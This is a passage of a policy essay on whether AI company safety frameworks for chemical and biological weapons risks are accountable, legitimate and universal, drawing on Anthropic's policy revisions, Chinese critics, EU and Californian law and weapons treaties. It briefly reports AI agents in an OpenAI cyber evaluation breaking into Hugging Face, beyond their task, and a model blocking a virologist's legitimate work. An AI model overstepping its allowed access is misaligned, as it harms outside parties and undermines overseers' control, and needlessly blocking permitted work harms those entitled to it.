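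The largest revision was version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, in which Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this by arguing that if one developer pauses while its competitors carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report a second justification from Anthropic. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. By offering this defence, Anthropic in effect admits that it had a financial interest in how it judged its own models.

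Anthropic now commits to delaying a model only when it has a clear lead over every competitor, or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Being able to help someone make a pathogen doesn't qualify a model as "highly capable". In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it had that freedom before it wrote any policy.

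Version 3.0 also dropped two of the four usual categories of WMD from the policy, radiological and nuclear risks. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no explanation, and they suggest it may have come to think these risks unlikely to lead to catastrophe. That could well be right, since the main obstacle to a nuclear bomb is getting the material, which a chatbot cannot supply. But nobody was in a position to require Anthropic to explain the change.

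In Anthropic's defence, its revision did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not have followed.

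The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for that. The footnote answers the charge that Anthropic broke a binding promise in February, but it doesn't help much against the accountability objection, because it means the pledge was never binding.

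Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times, including in May, when it rewrote the CB-2 threshold. Under the July version, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy, and the board approves changes to it after consulting the trust.

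This arrangement has real checks. Since April the trust has been able to demand an external review, and it approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must both approve. Outsiders also check Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but only whether it followed its procedures. However, no one outside the company can use the policy to stop a release.

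Rost rates the accountability of voluntary commitments like these as "failing" and says that none of Bovens's three conditions is met. That seems too harsh on two of them, information and debate. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1, for example, criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. He is right about the third, consequences. Rost made all the ratings himself and acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline cases.

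### What outsiders can find out

Anthropic publishes more than most developers, so its record may make the industry look better than it is. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader group of 16 companies that signed eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. One was to test models for dangers including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and another was to protect unreleased model files from theft.

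They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point if its publications showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model files was only 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

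These figures measure how much an outsider can verify, which for file security was almost nothing. They do not show that the companies broke their word about half the time. With one exception, the commitments did not require them to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models at all. The figures still support the accountability objection, because the public could not tell from most of these companies' publications whether they had taken the precautions they promised. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments.

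Other researchers have graded the frameworks. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated no company's risk management better than "weak" in 2025, with Anthropic highest at 35% and OpenAI at 33%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve developers' policies with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Holding developers to this demanding standard is fair if they want the public to trust them with dangers on the same scale, though they could object that nuclear engineers have had decades to work out what can go wrong with a reactor.

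More recent grades are only a little better. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave its highest grade in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a C+, to Anthropic, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers failed xAI, the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek. The index covers much more than WMD, and none of these raters can do more about a poor grade than publish it.

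An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how disclosure works when something goes wrong. In July, AI agents that the company was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. In August, OpenAI published a detailed account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR published an independent investigation. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and said it would rewrite its safety rules.

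The incident had nothing to do with WMD, and OpenAI was fairly open once it understood what had happened. However, the public first heard of the attack from the victim, and OpenAI chose its own remedy. A senator later opened an inquiry, but did so under the ordinary powers of Congress, not under any provision of OpenAI's framework.

### The reply that law now stands behind the frameworks

A defender of company frameworks could argue that this objection is out of date. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into legal requirements. Where the law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company is accountable to someone outside it.

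The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would satisfy all three of Bovens's conditions if the Commission used them well. Rost, however, rates accountability under the Act as "strained", partly because few member states had appointed their enforcement authorities on time. That delay matters less for the most capable models, which the Commission supervises directly.

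In the United States, California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is not much to a company of OpenAI's size. But to address silent amendments, the law also requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. Illinois's SB 315 also gives developers' frameworks legal force.

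Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it meets its obligations under SB 53 and similar laws through separate compliance frameworks. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with radiological and nuclear weapons, so the company still has legal duties on those dangers even though its best-known policy no longer covers them.

The US federal government has mostly relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. The accord could give outsiders better information, but it doesn't appoint anyone to rule on whether the companies comply.

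The claim that developers answer to nobody was nearly true in 2024 but is now too strong. How wrong it is depends on enforcement, which is untested. The European Commission's powers are two months old, and it has yet to show that it would take a popular model off the market because of a disputed biology test. The laws also protect people unevenly. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but a government in Africa or Central Asia has no comparable power over a developer in San Francisco.

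### The same test for states

China's alternative gives states the main role, so it is reasonable to ask who holds them accountable when they are suspected of breaking the rules on these weapons.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, each member decides for itself whether its research is peaceful. Members are supposed to exchange annual declarations about their laboratories, but many don't submit any. Governments write their own declarations, as AI companies write their own system cards, and no inspector verifies either. The Soviet Union, a founding member, ran an enormous biological weapons programme in breach of the convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. No government took the matter to the Security Council under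 the convention, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation there.

In 2022 Russia made the first formal complaint to the Council. It accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories, which both denied, and asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it failed without a veto. But the United States, one of the two accused, could have vetoed the investigation even if the other fourteen members had wanted it.

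The CWC is much stronger on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, in which OPCW inspectors go at short notice to any site in another member state. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No AI developer has agreed to inspections this intrusive.

Yet in the convention's first 25 years no member requested one. A government that makes a request risks a retaliatory one and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The threat alone may have deterred some cheating, though this is hard to prove. OPCW inspectors do regularly visit the sites that members declare, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. Stronger sanctions need the approval of the Security Council, where Russia and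 China vetoed a resolution in February 2017 that would have punished Syria for chemical attacks.

Nuclear safeguards have a similar weakness. Rost rates their accountability as "strong" because inspectors can measure physical things, such as centrifuges and traces of nuclear material, and report violations to a board of governments. But in Iran's case the consequences took decades to arrive, and the permanent members of the Security Council can protect themselves and their allies.

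When it comes to judging violations, a permanent member of the UN Security Council suspected of breaking the BWC is in much the same position as a developer with no regulator, because both can ignore complaints. China is a permanent member, so its diplomats can hardly argue that states are accountable and companies are not. They could fairly reply that China has asked for a BWC verification mechanism. That would provide better information about compliance, but a violation would presumably still go to the Security Council.

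States are more accountable than companies when it comes to changing the rules. No government can rewrite the BWC alone, because an amendment takes effect only after a majority of members accept it, and then only for those that do. A government that wants to escape its obligations must withdraw, giving the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and a statement of its reasons. Anthropic did not have to give anyone a comparable explanation when it removed nuclear weapons from its policy.

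The objection therefore keeps some force against company frameworks that have no law behind them, but has less in Europe and California. Accountability requires an outside authority with the power to act. The European Commission could be one without a treaty or a UN vote, so the objection does not by itself favour the United Nations. A Chinese critic who prefers the UN also needs to explain why European or Californian officials should not settle these questions for everyone else.

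## The legitimacy objection: who has the right to decide what risk the world accepts

The legitimacy objection is about who has the right to decide, so it can apply even to a conscientious company or a well-run foreign regulator if the people who bear the risk have no part in the decision. If a European official penalises Anthropic over a badly judged biology test, for example, the company has been held accountable. But a pathogen made with a model's help could also reach a family in Lagos, who are no better represented in Brussels than in San Francisco.

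### Legitimacy by source and by result

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. A rule has input legitimacy if the people it affects had a say in making it, directly or through a representative. It has output legitimacy if it works without burdening them more than they can accept. For example, most voters tolerate an independent central bank setting interest rates as long as prices stay stable. The bank also has some input legitimacy, because an elected parliament usually gave it its task.

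The Chinese objection is mainly about where the authority to decide comes from. *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2025) summarizes China's approach as AI governance that should be "discussed by all, promoted by all", with benefits shared by all. Even if Anthropic's classifiers stopped every would-be poisoner for fifty years, someone who holds this view could still object that nobody had consulted the rest of the world. Guo Jiakun's remark about single enterprises, by contrast, was about results.

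Rost uses a third definition, somewhere between these two. A decision is legitimate if the decision-maker publicly justifies it with reasons that the people bound by it could reasonably accept. Anthropic partly meets this standard by publishing system cards, but explaining a decision to people does not give them a say in it. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical AI as "adequate" on legitimacy, partly because qualified outsiders can review the evidence and partly because the agency has had a legislative mandate for decades. AI developers can make outside review easier by publishing more, but they cannot give themselves a legislative mandate.

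### From a shared danger to a right to be consulted

As with accountability, a critic has to supply the steps of the argument. A pandemic would harm people everywhere, and a chemical attack could happen in any city where someone can use the model. When a developer sets a capability threshold, it decides how much of that danger to tolerate before adding protection. The critic would conclude that one company in one country has no right to set that threshold for people elsewhere who never consented to the risk.

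The first step is stronger for biology than for chemistry. An engineered virus would spread beyond the country where it was made. A nerve agent released in a station kills people in and near it, so the national government can reasonably claim the main say over that risk.

The argument about thresholds needs correcting because a threshold determines when stronger safeguards begin, while the company accepts the remaining risk when it releases the model, as Anthropic did with Opus 5. Critics should therefore object to the release as well as the threshold.

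When a company decides that its safeguards are good enough to release a model, people abroad have to live with the consequences. A defender of company frameworks might argue that a company needs no permission to limit its own conduct, and that Anthropic's framework restricts Anthropic. This is right about the framework taken by itself, and it would be odd to tell a developer to wait for a UN vote before blocking questions about nerve agents. But the argument does not cover the decision to release the model.

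The demand for consent is also too strong. If everyone exposed to a risk had to agree to it, no country could build a nuclear reactor near a border or license research on dangerous viruses. The UN's International Law Commission proposed a weaker standard in draft articles completed in 2001. Under these, a state should authorise hazardous activities on its territory in advance, and notify and consult other states that an accident would probably harm, but those states have no veto. The articles are not a treaty, and the commission had physical hazards such as dams and chemical plants in mind, so they may not cover a model that causes harm only when a criminal uses it. Still, they suggest a more defensible version of the objection, in which governments elsewhere have a right to be consulted before a developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

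Consultation might produce looser rules. A government with few laboratories might want AI models to block fewer biology requests, because its scientists need the help and it considers an attack unlikely. In the Tsinghua University collection on misuse by non-state actors, Sun Chenghao asks rule-makers to take full account of the views of developing countries and not simply label them "unsafe regions". If rule-makers did this, the resulting thresholds might have more legitimacy because of whose views they reflect, but give less protection.

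### Whose power the Chinese critics object to

Fu Cong's speech to the Security Council on 19 December 2024 is the clearest official Chinese statement about who may make the rules. The US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, presided over the session (UN Security Council, *9821st meeting*, 2024). Fu said that AI was not "a cake for a small group of people" and that a small number of countries should not determine its global governance (Zhang, *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*, 2024). He opposed imposing a few countries' rules on the others and asked for better representation of developing countries.

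Fu was attacking other governments. The dangers he listed, by Zhang's account, were hacking, data fraud and the spread of military AI, and he did not mention AI developers or biological weapons. A critic using the speech against Anthropic has to add that a single company with no electorate has even less right than a handful of governments to write rules for everyone. That inference seems fair, although a company framework is not imposed on other countries as an export control is.

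Xiao Qian writes about companies directly when she discusses whether closed models, which people can use only through the developer, are safer than open-weight ones. She grants that a closed model makes centralised safeguards easier. But she warns that concentrating the most important capabilities in a few technology giants may create a new technological monopoly and an imbalance in governance, and she calls this concentration of power a systemic risk that deserves careful assessment. Her point is awkward for company frameworks because their protections against weapons misuse mostly depend on the developer keeping control of the model, and the control Anthropic uses to block a poisoner also lets it decide what each of its other users may do.

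Xiao suggests that countries explore common norms on which AI capabilities need special caution. Governments would then be discussing what the thresholds should be, which comes closest in the collection to a remedy for the legitimacy problem. She leaves the testing to companies and asks countries to share only the decision about thresholds.

Liao Fan, who heads the world economics and politics institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes a broader complaint in *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理* (2026), an article for the Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily. He writes that a few developed countries have built monopolies in core algorithms, advanced computing and important data, and that they export the technology, control the standards and keep the benefits. He adds that large platforms turn data from developing countries into capital without giving a share to the people who produced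 it.

This argument is mostly about who profits. Liao does not mention company safety frameworks, and breaking up every monopoly he describes would not necessarily give Nigeria a say over a biology threshold. His discussion of security is closer to the legitimacy objection. He warns that terrorists could use open models or commercial services to make dangerous materials, and he calls for "common security", under which no state places its own security above that of others. He also opposes using security as a reason to restrict other countries' AI development. A threshold that protects Americans from bioterrorism by denying foreign scientists a useful tool could violate both principles.

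His colleague Wang Junsheng (2026), in *让人工智能技术更好造福人类社会*, goes further and says that "algorithmic power" is displacing traditional governing bodies. That would be a good summary of the objection to company frameworks, but he then blames a few Western countries for trying to reshape global governance. Chinese writers often move between American companies and the American government as if the two had the same interests. Their interests seem to differ, since Anthropic has called for international agreements and Washington has rejected them.

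Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin of Fudan University propose a different remedy in *"主权人工智能"在"全球南方"的兴起及中国的合作应对* (2026). They argue that states must take the leading role on AI safety because AI changes fast and is hard to control. They call this approach "sovereign AI" and study its use in Brazil and Indonesia. It may give a country more control over the systems its people use and more weight in negotiations. But even if Indonesia supervised every model in the country perfectly, it could still suffer from a virus that someone made elsewhere with a model unknown to its regulators.

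European regulation would not satisfy these critics either. The Hong Kong outlet HK01, in its introduction to a Chinese journal article it reprinted, suggests that the most dangerous way to fall behind may be to have no part in making the rules, including those that define safety. The article treats the EU's AI Act as an example, arguing that it turns European ideas of safety and transparency into conditions for market entry that companies from poorer countries struggle to meet. On this view, a threshold written by the European Commission would be more accountable than one written by Anthropic, but people in Jakarta would have had no more say in it.

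### Who got to use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic settled such a question in 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model, from public release. A columnist for UN Today recounts that the company instead gave access, with usage credits, to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions. The model might have been able to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. The columnist complains that a private company chose the recipients without a government mandate or international oversight.

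The decision looks sensible judged by its results. Organisations that defend widely used software could look for weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool, and Anthropic gave up revenue to let them do so.

Judged by its source, the decision had little legitimacy outside the company. Suppose that a water utility in Peru buys its control software from a firm on Anthropic's list. It gets the repairs without knowing that the model exists. A second utility, which uses software written by a local company, gets nothing and may face attackers with a similar model before anyone has checked its systems. Neither utility was represented when the decision was made. Rost's test of "non-domination", which he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is whether affected people can challenge or override the decisions of those with power over them. The second utility could not challenge or override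 Anthropic's decision, however good the company's reasons were.

Anthropic would have faced this problem whatever it chose. Releasing the model to everyone would have exposed the same utilities to attack without asking them, and withholding it from everyone would have denied defenders a useful tool. Once the model existed, somebody had to decide, and no public body had the authority to decide for both Peru and the United States. The case is therefore a stronger reason to criticize the lack of such a body than to criticize Anthropic's conduct.

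The danger here was cyber attack, but Anthropic makes the same kind of choice in biology. When Opus 5.5 blocks legitimate work by a virologist in Dhaka, she has to apply to an American company's verification programme, whatever her own government thinks of her laboratory.

### The reply that the companies have the expertise

Developers know their models better than anyone else. They can test a model before adding safeguards, and they employ people who can interpret the results. Diplomats cannot determine by vote whether a model can guide someone through making a toxin. Chinese commentators accept much of this. Before the Security Council's September 2026 meeting, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were due to brief members along with Altman and Amodei, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026). The Chinese experts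 Zhang cites welcomed the growing role of Chinese companies in such discussions.

Knowing how likely a harm is doesn't entitle an expert to decide how much of that risk other people should accept. An engineer can estimate that a dam has a one in ten thousand chance of failing in a given year, but her training gives her no special right to accept that risk on behalf of the villagers downstream.

The two questions are harder to separate with AI. A scientist who decides whether a model meets Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is partly measuring the model and partly judging how cautious to be. An outside body that set the acceptable level of risk would depend on developers' evidence to know whether a model exceeded it. Governments can reduce this dependence by hiring their own testers, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute, but most countries cannot afford to. In *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* (2026),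 Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, concedes that AI safety demands a high level of technical skill and describes developing countries as "structurally absent" from global governance.

The reply therefore refutes the view that states should govern these risks without the companies, but not the objection that companies should not choose the acceptable level of risk by themselves.

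### Governments and their peoples

The United Nations represents governments, many of which, including China's, did not win a competitive election. A vote by such a government is poor evidence that its people accept a risk. The General Assembly also gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with over 1.4 billion. If legitimacy by source requires the consent of the people exposed to a risk, a UN majority does not establish it.

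One contribution to the Tsinghua collection shows that the difficulty also exists within China. Li Qiang, a law professor in Beijing (not the premier of the same name), writes that AI's safety risks ultimately affect the public and that public participation is essential. His example is a system for reporting abuses online to platforms and regulators. This lets people complain about harm after it has happened, but gives them no influence over how much risk the authorities accept.

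This reply seriously weakens the argument from consent. A supporter of the Chinese position would do better to argue that governments represent people better than companies do. Even an unelected government has some reason to keep its people alive, and other states recognise it as speaking for them. Anthropic's managers and trustees have no such relationship with a farmer in Laos. Bad representation is probably better than none, at least where a government and its people have the same interests, as they mostly do over pandemics.

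Democratic regulation in the United States would solve the problem only for Americans, who can vote to replace the people who regulate Anthropic. At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that his government's primary responsibility was to make sure that advanced AI would "benefit our citizens", as dpa-AFX reports. He also said that the United States "totally rejects" any scheme of global control. An elected government is entitled to put its own voters first, so people in other countries cannot rely on it to weigh the risks to them.

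### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the veto

States' own rules on weapons of mass destruction are very unequal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it carried out its first test in October 1964, but India, which first tested in 1974, did not. India has never joined the treaty and calls it discriminatory. China also objected in the treaty's early years, denouncing it as a way to preserve the superpowers' nuclear monopoly, and joined only in 1992.

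The Security Council has five permanent members with a veto and ten elected members without one. In 2004 those fifteen governments, including China's, adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member state. India, which had no seat at the time, objected that the Council was legislating for countries that had taken no part in the decision. The resolution is a clear case of a few countries writing rules for the rest. Fu, who represented a country with a veto, criticized that practice in his 2024 speech in the same chamber.

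A Chinese diplomat could answer that states can consent to unequal terms. About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and those without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Some joined under pressure, and many complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their commitments, but each government decided for itself whether to join. Consent to Resolution 1540 is less direct, because it rests on the UN Charter, in which members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions.

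The third reply refutes the claim that states treat each other as equals simply because they are states, and with it much of the argument from sovereign equality in Chinese official texts. The point about consent mostly stands, because no foreign government has agreed to let Anthropic decide anything.

China could avoid the charge of hypocrisy by relying on the UN's more equal bodies. In September 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that the new scientific panel and the Global Dialogue would "provide every country a seat at the table", according to a United Nations transcript. But neither body can make binding decisions. The Security Council can, but it is the least equal of the three. Xue writes that nobody has resolved this contradiction between broad inclusion and effective rules.

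He proposes that standards organisations and research institutes handle technical matters, such as mutual recognition of safety tests, and that the major powers settle highly sensitive ones in bilateral talks or small groups. Help with weapons of mass destruction would presumably count as highly sensitive. Zheng Lefeng similarly wants China and the United States to agree on a list of "red lines" and then widen the agreement through multilateral bodies. Both scholars would therefore let very few countries write the first draft of the most important rules, which is sensible because those countries have most of the technology.

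The Non-Proliferation Treaty came about in much this way. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the text, the General Assembly commended it in 1968 by 95 votes to 4, and each government then chose whether to join. That choice gave the treaty most of its legitimacy by source. Anthropic can consult foreign governments about a threshold, but its present policy gives them no way to ratify or reject one.

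## The universality objection: rules that bind only the firms that volunteer

Someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one model that will give it. A company's safety framework binds only that company, so a critic can argue that even a perfect framework fails if other developers have none.

That is an argument about covering every developer. "Universality" can also mean that every state takes part in the rules, which is closer to what China wants when it asks for "equal rules for all countries" and appeals to sovereign equality. A third meaning is that every state keeps access to the technology's peaceful uses. These aims can conflict. For example, a developer that publishes a model's files for anyone to download gives every country access to it but gives up most of its control over misuse.

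### Who signed at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea secured at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are the closest thing to a common rule for developers. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. According to the UK government, they also agreed that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

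Zhipu, a Beijing start-up that now trades as Z.ai, was the only signatory from mainland China. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a similar domestic document that December.

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them from mainland China. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed no further additions by June 2026.

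Some signatories have not published a framework. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve that had. The three Chinese signatories had not, and neither had Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower.

The Future of Life Institute compared nine leading developers using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks. Zhipu and Mistral had signed but had not published a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had done neither. All four companies without a framework have released open-weight models. The lack of a framework does the most damage with these models, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

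As Wang and colleagues point out, voluntary measures carry no penalty, so a company can stay out, or sign and do very little. The European Code of Practice is also voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison took no public position. But the code is backed by the AI Act, which Meta must still obey in Europe, whereas no similar law backs the promises made at Seoul.

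### Gaps between countries and gaps between models

In the Tsinghua collection on misuse by non-state actors, Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at the university's security centre, attributes gaps in regulation to differences between national systems. The European Union has strict risk-based rules, the United States relies more on industry to regulate itself, and developing countries lack the capacity to regulate. Sun calls the result "regulatory low ground" (监管洼地), which terrorists can exploit because governments cannot effectively supervise AI across borders.

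Someone in a country with no AI regulator might rent a server in a second country to run a model from a third. Sun notes that the supplier, the server, the user and the audience for terrorist material are often in different places, and the police in each have little authority over the rest. He is writing about terrorists' use of language models in general and gives more space to propaganda and recruitment than to weapons, but his argument applies to weapons with little change.

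The objection applies as much to states as to companies. Two of the three weaknesses on his list, the mismatch between European law and American practice and the lack of capacity elsewhere, are failures of governments. Transferring the rules from companies to states would still leave places with weaker rules unless those states adopted similar rules and could enforce them.

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection from the Brookings Institution in Washington, Kyle Chan describes "safety arbitrage", in which people seeking to misuse AI move between models to find the least restrictive one. He proposes common safety guidelines for American and Chinese models, with limits on what a model will tell users about cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

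Zheng Lefeng, in the same collection, doubts that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough. He wants to widen any such agreement because misusers could go to a developer elsewhere. His objection depends on how good the models made elsewhere are, and Chan says that the vast majority of top models come from American or Chinese laboratories. Chan is probably right about where the danger lies for the next few years, but Zheng's point will matter more if developers in other countries catch up.

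### What one company's restriction buys

Suppose that on 1 January a developer finds that its new model can guide a biology graduate past a step that most amateurs fail. The developer blocks such help, and no other model can yet provide it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If the dangerous ability spread with the same delay, an open-weight model would have it by about 1 May, and anyone with some technical skill could remove that model's refusals.

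The restriction would have given defenders about four months, which is worth having. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could use the time to improve how they screen orders, and the developer could warn governments about what was coming. If the developer restricted each new model in the same way, people who relied on open-weight models would always be some months behind the defenders.

But if a rival released an equally capable model without safeguards on 1 February, the restriction would have provided only one month of protection. The least careful of the leading developers determines how long the protection lasts, which is the best argument for rules that cover all of them.

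The four-month figure is an average gap in general ability, not a forecast of when terrorists will be able to make a weapon. On some dates the gap was shorter. Epoch measures ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The gap on that index averaged 8 points, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is different for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. For cyber attack, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports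 that British and American government testers then found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was far behind the leading American models on cyber attack.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two. None of these figures measures how much a model helps someone make a pathogen.

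Even a better measure of the lag would not show whether a trailing model is dangerous, because the lag is relative to the leading model and the danger depends on whether a model can do a particular harmful thing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models already outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. If the leading models are well past the level an amateur needs to cause harm, a model four months behind may be past it too.

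Epoch's data illustrate how this could happen. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, as though it had CB-1 capabilities, which means it could significantly help people with basic training. Sonnet 4.6 scored 152.6 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. A general score can't show that Kimi K2.6 would help anyone make a chemical or biological weapon. But if general ability is even a rough guide, people could download a model with similar capabilities about two months after Anthropic began guarding Sonnet 4.6's.

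The lag can also make the danger look worse than it is. A model supplies knowledge and advice, but the biology graduate still needs the starting materials, the equipment, some lab practice and the will to do it.

The universality objection is therefore strongest for CB-1, because models well behind the leaders may already give that kind of help. It is weaker for CB-2, which requires a model to replace the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic does not think even its strongest models can do that yet. When a model can, its developer's restriction will cover most of the danger until others catch up.

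### Peaceful use and the fear of technology denial

If every developer adopted Anthropic's biology safeguards, a virologist in Nairobi whose work the classifiers blocked could not use another developer's model instead.

The negotiators of the weapons treaties faced the same problem, because the knowledge used to make weapons is also used to produce vaccines, fertiliser and electricity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members of the BWC promise to allow the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and the CWC contains a similar promise. For a country with no weapons programme and few laboratories, these provisions were much of the reason to join.

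Many developing countries think the richer members have not kept their part of the agreement. Some forty governments coordinate their export controls on chemicals, microbes and laboratory equipment through the Australia Group, an informal club that does not include China. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China that expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes. The United States and most of its allies voted against it.

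Technology denial means withholding a technology from a country in the name of security, with the effect, and perhaps the aim, of keeping that country behind. With AI, the fear is that a safeguard against bioterrorists will become a reason to refuse advanced models to whole nations. Qi Haotian of Peking University, another contributor to the Brookings collection, warns that rules focused narrowly on restriction may raise barriers for "late-developing economies". He wants cooperation to build up other countries' capacity, not exclude them. Zheng would avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and concentrate on the most catastrophic uses.

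Unlike his two colleagues, Sun Chenghao proposes that governments place highly capable models and key equipment under multilateral export controls, and that cloud companies check who is renting computing power to train large models. He concedes that existing controls mostly serve to win a technological competition, but thinks they also help somewhat to keep powerful models from unidentified users. So not all Chinese scholars regard export controls as a pretext for denying other countries technology, at least when several countries run the controls together.

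Recent American practice gives the fear some basis. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026, within days of the public release of Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive citing national security. The model was in use again by August, but researchers abroad had learned that Washington could cut off their access. Anthropic itself did not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere.

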